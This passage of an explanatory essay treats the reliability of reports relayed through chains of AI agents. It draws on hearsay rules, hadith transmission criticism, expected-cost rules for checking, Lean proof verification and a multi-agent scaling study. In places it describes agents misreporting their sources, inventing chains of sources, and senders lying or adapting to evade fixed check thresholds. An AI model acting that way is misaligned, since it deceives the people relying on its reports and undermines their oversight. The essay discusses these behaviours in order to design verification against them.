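When there is no record of the approval, the paying agent has only the subagent's message saying "approved". It can put the batch in a basket, which is easy to undo, and ask the engineer before it pays. The plant could also decide in advance that its agents may act on a relayed approval alone for refundable purchases under, say, $20. No user would have approved some of those payments, but someone entitled to spend the money would have accepted that risk, and the plant's policy, not the subagent's message, would authorize each payment.

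The word "approved" can also mislead on the way back up the chain. OpenAI's *Release notes* for a feature that lets agents buy things with a stored card warn that "approval alone doesn't confirm an order" and that users should check for the merchant's confirmation. If the orchestrator tells the engineer that the purchase is approved, she should ask it for the order number.

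## Deciding when to refuse a relayed report or check its source

A recipient with a doubtful report can believe it less, refuse to consider it, or check the source. Courts and religious scholars worked out rules for relayed reports centuries ago, and both reject many reports that are probably true.

### Why courts exclude hearsay

Suppose the plant sues the coating's manufacturer, and the engineer testifies that a laboratory technician told her the scales were faulty. This is *hearsay*, a statement made outside court that someone offers in court to prove that it is true. An American court will usually exclude it. The manufacturer's lawyer can question the engineer, but her answers won't show whether the technician, who isn't there to be questioned, examined the scales properly or had a grudge against the laboratory.

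The rule protects against mistakes and lies that nobody in the courtroom can expose, and it gives the plant's lawyers a reason to find the technician. But it also keeps some true reports from the jury. If the technician has died and no exception applies, the court loses what may be the only evidence about the scales. The exceptions cover statements that people usually have good reason to make accurately, such as routine business records and what patients tell doctors to get treatment.

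Many reports contain other reports. Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 805, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 805. Hearsay Within Hearsay*, a court can admit hearsay within hearsay if each part falls under an exception to the rule against hearsay. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 805*, a state version, gives the example of a nurse's note of what a patient said. The note and the patient's remark are separate statements, so the court needs a ground for admitting each.

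According to the commentary in Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 805 Hearsay within hearsay*, a report in which every level qualifies for a hearsay exception is as trustworthy as hearsay with only one level. That is mathematically wrong, because each added level lowers the chance that all of them relayed the report accurately, even if every level passes the same test. The error does little harm in court, where reports seldom have more than two or three levels. A developer who copied the rule for AI agents would need a limit for the whole chain as well as a standard for each link.

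Excluding weak evidence can be better than relying on the recipient to give it little weight, because the recipient may give it too much. Courts worry that jurors will do this with hearsay, and the AI Village agents' search for a mailing list suggests that models can do it too. If an orchestrator is bad at discounting weak evidence, a developer may do better to have a program remove unsourced claims before the orchestrator reads them. Subagents will then need to supply sources for their findings to count, much as lawyers need to find the witness with first-hand knowledge.

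### Where the proposed US rule on AI evidence stands

American hearsay rules apply to statements by people. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to deal with part of this problem. The rule would cover machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same content would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The evidence would have to meet the standards for expert testimony, which require sufficient data and a reliable method reliably applied to the case. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who presents a facial recognition result but only "pressed the button" and doesn't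 know how the system works. Similarly, an orchestrator often passes on a subagent's answer without knowing how the subagent produced it.

The rule is not in force and may never be. The committee released it for public comment in August 2025. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and the American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend action for the time being. It narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence and added a requirement to notify the other side. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes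 it as a chance to evaluate whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as slowly moving toward shelving the project.

Jeffrey Bellin, the law professor whose article Legal Theory Blog summarizes, would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Courts would then exclude AI statements by default and admit those that fit an exception. Furman thinks the hearsay rule is a poor fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Excluding a person's statement encourages a party to bring that person to court, but there is no equivalent for a chatbot. Bellin would presumably reply that the rule works mainly through its exceptions, which courts already use to sort statements from people who never appear.

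The redrafted Rule 707 is the more useful model for agents. It normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Some commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests, which a developer can run on a chain of agents. Questioning a subagent afterward, by contrast, mostly produces more claims from that subagent.

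### Chains of named narrators

Hadith are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said or did. Each comes with an *isnad*, a list of the people who passed it on, in the form "A told me that B told him that C heard the Prophet say". A standard definition, from the thirteenth-century scholar Ibn al-Salah, is that a report is sound if its chain is unbroken, every narrator is upright and accurate, and the report neither contradicts better-attested ones nor has a hidden defect.

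To apply these tests, scholars compiled biographical dictionaries that recorded when narrators lived, where they travelled, who taught them and how good their memories were. If a narrator was born after the person he cited had died, somebody was missing from the chain. Scholars judged character and accuracy separately, so an honest man with a poor memory could still be a weak narrator. When a narrator became confused in old age, critics accepted what his students had heard before then and rejected or doubted the rest.

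These rules protect against gaps, liars and careless narrators, but they also reject some true reports. An accurate report fails if a name is missing from its chain or if nothing is known about one of the people named. Scholars recovered some of these reports by comparing chains. A report from a narrator with a weak memory could gain credibility if it also arrived by another route, though a known liar's report generally could not. Scholars also valued short chains, and some travelled a long way to hear a report from someone closer to its source.

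Much of this carries over to AI agents, and some of it is easier to do with them. A program can log every handoff, so nobody has to work out from dates whether two agents could have exchanged a message. Developers can keep a separate record for each version of a model, just as critics separated a narrator's early reports from his late ones. They can also grade a subagent's honesty separately from its accuracy on each kind of task.

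Hadith critics used the word *tadlis* for concealing a defect in a chain of transmission, for instance by using a vague "from B" when the narrator had heard the report from someone else. An orchestrator does something similar when it writes "the paper reports 18 percent" after reading only a summary of the paper.

The method can fail because people can invent chains as well as reports. The historian Joseph Schacht argued in 1950 that people created many isnads later and extended them backwards to reach the Prophet. Other historians think he went much too far, but agents can also invent chains, which is another reason to have a program record who handled a claim.

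### When a check is worth its cost

Neither system includes a price for checking. For an agent, checking may be cheap enough that refusing a report would be a waste, or so expensive that it should accept some risk. A simple rule is to check when

probability of error × loss from acting on the error > cost of the check.

Suppose that acting on a false report would cost 100 and a check costs 5, in dollars or any other unit. A check is then worth its cost if the probability of error is above 5 percent. With a fidelity of 0.99 per link and a prior of 0.2, the earlier formula for belief after a chain gives a probability of error of 0.8 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ):

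| Links | Probability of error | Expected loss without a check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2.4% | 2.38 |
| 6 | 4.7% | 4.68 |
| 7 | 5.4% | 5.43 |
| 10 | 7.6% | 7.65 |
| 20 | 14.6% | 14.57 |

A report can go unchecked through six links but needs a check after the seventh. This limit is sensitive to the fidelity. At 0.95, the expected loss is already 7.8 after two links, so a report can go unchecked only if it has passed through a single link. The limit is less sensitive to the prior. For an exact figure that nobody would have guessed, the prior is close to zero, and the report needs a check after six links instead of seven.

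The rule assumes that a recipient that doesn't check the report will act on it, but the recipient can also refuse it. Suppose that acting on a true report brings a gain of only 4. After six links, acting without a check gains 3.8 on average from true reports and loses 4.7 from false ones, for a net loss of 0.9. Checking reduces the payoff by 5, which is more than the report could ever be worth, so the recipient should refuse it. If a true report were worth 20, both acting and checking would be much better than refusing. Refusal therefore makes sense for reports that are risky to act on and not valuable enough to verify, a much smaller group than the reports a court would exclude.

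The rule also assumes that the check would catch the error. In the earlier example with three links, the engineer was 59 percent confident that the coating cuts corrosion by a tenth or more, so in 100 cases like this, the coating would fall short in about 41. Opening the paper would expose only six or seven of those, because in the rest the chain reported the paper correctly and the paper's result was misleading. Before recoating the plant, she would learn far more by testing the coating on some pipe, though that takes longer.

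### Which link to check

If the original source is available, the recipient should normally compare the final message with it, because this catches errors from every link. A comparison with the message just before the final one catches only the last link's errors, which are about a seventh of the total in a chain of seven equally reliable links.

If nobody acts on the report before the end of the chain, one comparison with the source just before the decision is enough, so a chain of twenty links doesn't necessarily need a check every seven. Earlier checks are useful when other work depends on the claim. If the subagent misread the 18 percent figure, the orchestrator will base its estimate of the payback period on the error, and finding the error at the end means redoing the estimate.

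If the recipient can check only one handoff, the best choice is the one with the highest failure rate multiplied by the damage a failure would cause, which may not be the latest. In several of the experiments described above, the first step did the most harm, so in the coating example the developer would compare the subagent's notes with the paper.

To repair the chain, a developer needs to find the faulty link. If every message is on file, the developer can do this without reading them all. In a chain of sixteen links, the developer can check whether the figure is already wrong in the eighth message, then keep checking halfway along the part where the error must have entered. The developer can find the link where the figure first went wrong in four checks, provided that no later link corrected it.

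### Random checks and checkers with the same blind spots

A recipient that follows the rule strictly will never check a report that has come through six links. If an update to the model then lowers the fidelity of each link from 0.99 to 0.95, the probability of error rises from 5 to 21 percent, but the recipient keeps using the old figure and nobody notices. If the recipient also checked one report in twenty at random, at an average cost of 0.25 per report, it would find an error within about a hundred reports on average.

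Random checks also help against senders who would adapt to a fixed threshold. If a sender gains 10 from an undetected falsehood and loses 90 from a detected one, checking more than one report in ten makes lying unprofitable. This works only if the sender has something to lose, so for a subagent the penalty has to fall on the company that runs it.

Spot checks are much better at finding repeated errors than single ones. Checking one claim in ten at random gives an 88 percent chance of catching at least one of twenty false claims, but only a 10 percent chance of catching a false claim if there is only one. If an important decision depends on one claim, spot checks are no substitute for checking that claim.

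The value of a check also depends on who does it, because a checker that misses some errors prevents proportionally less expected loss. In the example with seven links, a checker that misses one error in ten prevents a loss of 4.9, slightly less than its cost of 5. Suppose the checker is a copy of the sender and misses six errors in ten because it tends to misread the same tables. It then prevents a loss of only 2.2, and the check would not be worth its cost until the seventeenth link.

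A pass from such a checker is also weaker evidence. If neither checker ever rejects a true claim, a pass from the better one raises the recipient's confidence from 94.6 to 99.4 percent, while a pass from the copy raises it to 96.7. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) uses a pattern from gene regulation as a model for requiring a second, independent approval before an action, and derives error limits that allow for correlated mistakes between approvers. A developer still has to measure the correlation. A different kind of checker, such as a program that searches the paper for the quoted sentence, will often share fewer of the sender's mistakes than another language model would.

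### Results the recipient can verify

Some reports contain everything the recipient needs to check them, so they can pass through any number of relays without becoming less credible. If a message claims that 8,051 is 83 × 97, the recipient can check by multiplying the two numbers, no matter who sent the message or how many agents handled it.

Formal proofs are the most powerful case. Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules. If a proof passes through 100 relays, and each leaves the file unchanged with probability 0.99, it arrives unchanged only 37 percent of the time. But the kernel will almost always reject a damaged proof, and the recipient can then ask for another copy. If the kernel accepts an altered file and the statement is the same,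 the file is still a proof, so relays can't make a false theorem pass.

A false statement has almost no chance of passing the Lean kernel, whatever path the file took, so a pass has a high likelihood ratio in favor of the statement. With an ordinary report, a failed link can easily produce the same words as a working one. The recipient has to run Lean itself or get the result from a program it trusts, because the message "Lean accepted the proof" is testimony and loses credibility with each relay like any other.

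The kernel also doesn't check whether the statement is the one the recipient wanted. Suppose a mathematician asks for a proof that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. The formal statement should be that for every number n there is a larger number p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. If an agent instead writes that p or p + 2 is prime, the statement follows easily from Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Lean will accept the proof, even though it shows nothing about pairs.

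Other mismatches are harder to see. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a formula may not mean what it would on paper. A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other is true but useless. An author can also add an unproved axiom or write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Lean warns about "sorry", and a command lists the axioms a theorem depends on.

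These problems affect questions sent down the chain as well as reports sent back. If the mathematician's question passes through three agents before one of them writes it in Lean, and each preserves it with probability 0.95, the formal statement matches her question only about 86 percent of the time, so even a certain theorem may not answer it. She can avoid this by either writing the formal statement herself or reading it and every unfamiliar definition it uses, and then having a program confirm that the returned proof is for exactly that statement. A statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so this is far less work than reading the proof.

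Few of the engineer's questions have answers like this. She can redo the payback calculation in a spreadsheet, and a program can confirm that a quotation is on page 7. She can open a retraction notice that an agent reports finding, but if it reports that there is no retraction, she must repeat the search or trust the agent that ran it. No file that the chain could send her would prove that the coating works in sea water.

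### Errors with and without a central coordinator

A developer can route every agent's work through a coordinator that compares the results before combining them, instead of leaving checks to the recipient. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement against several others. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four sets of tasks: financial analysis, web research, planning in the game Minecraft, and office work. All arrangements had the same tools and total token budget.

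| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Extra turns compared with one agent | Reported error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, answers combined at the end | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Agents debating with one another | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Coordinator plus direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

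According to the abstract, separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and a coordinator contains this to 4.4. The 17.2 figure cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, although the first version of the paper defines amplification as the group's failure probability divided by a single agent's. A single agent failed on 53.4 percent of the tasks, so no group could fail even twice as often. The separate agents failed on 63 percent, which is 1.18 times as often.

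A later version, which adds two benchmarks and raises the number of tested configurations from 180 to 260, separates two kinds of amplification. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are *trace-level* amplification, calculated from the tokens in the records of the agents' work. *Task-level* amplification compares failures on the tasks, and is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Kim and colleagues also use the same trace-level figure for an arrangement on every benchmark. In the first version, higher amplification went with significantly worse results on tasks that involve many tools, but that relationship is no longer significant in the later version. The 17.2 figure therefore shouldn't be used to calculate how often a system will be wrong.

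The paper's rates of factual error are more informative. Agents that could check one another made 22.7 percent fewer factual errors than a single agent on average, and 31.4 percent fewer in financial analysis, where the answers are numbers and easy to compare. Agents working separately made 4.6 percent more errors than a single agent. A coordinator seems to have helped most with omitted context, the kind of failure that loses "fresh water". Agents failed to mention something they needed in 8.3 percent of cases with a coordinator and 24.1 percent when they worked separately. The paper reports a 66.8 percent reduction with a coordinator, but that is measured from the top of a baseline range of 15.8 to 25.2 percent, and the reduction from the bottom would be about 47 percent.

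Kim and colleagues attribute these gains to verification. That is plausible, but a coordinator also divides up the work and passes on findings, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking. None of the arrangements sent a report down a long line of agents, so the results don't show how faithfully each link passes a report on. The models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind current ones.

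Fewer errors didn't always mean more completed tasks. A coordinator raised the completion rate from 35 to 63 percent in financial analysis, where agents could study revenue and costs separately. In the Minecraft tasks, where each step changes the conditions for the next, the coordinator lowered the rate from 57 to 28 percent. The later version's most robust finding is that extra agents help less, or do harm, once a single agent can complete about 45 percent of the tasks. To read one eleven-page paper about a coating, the developer should try a single agent first and use the saved turns to open the paper again.
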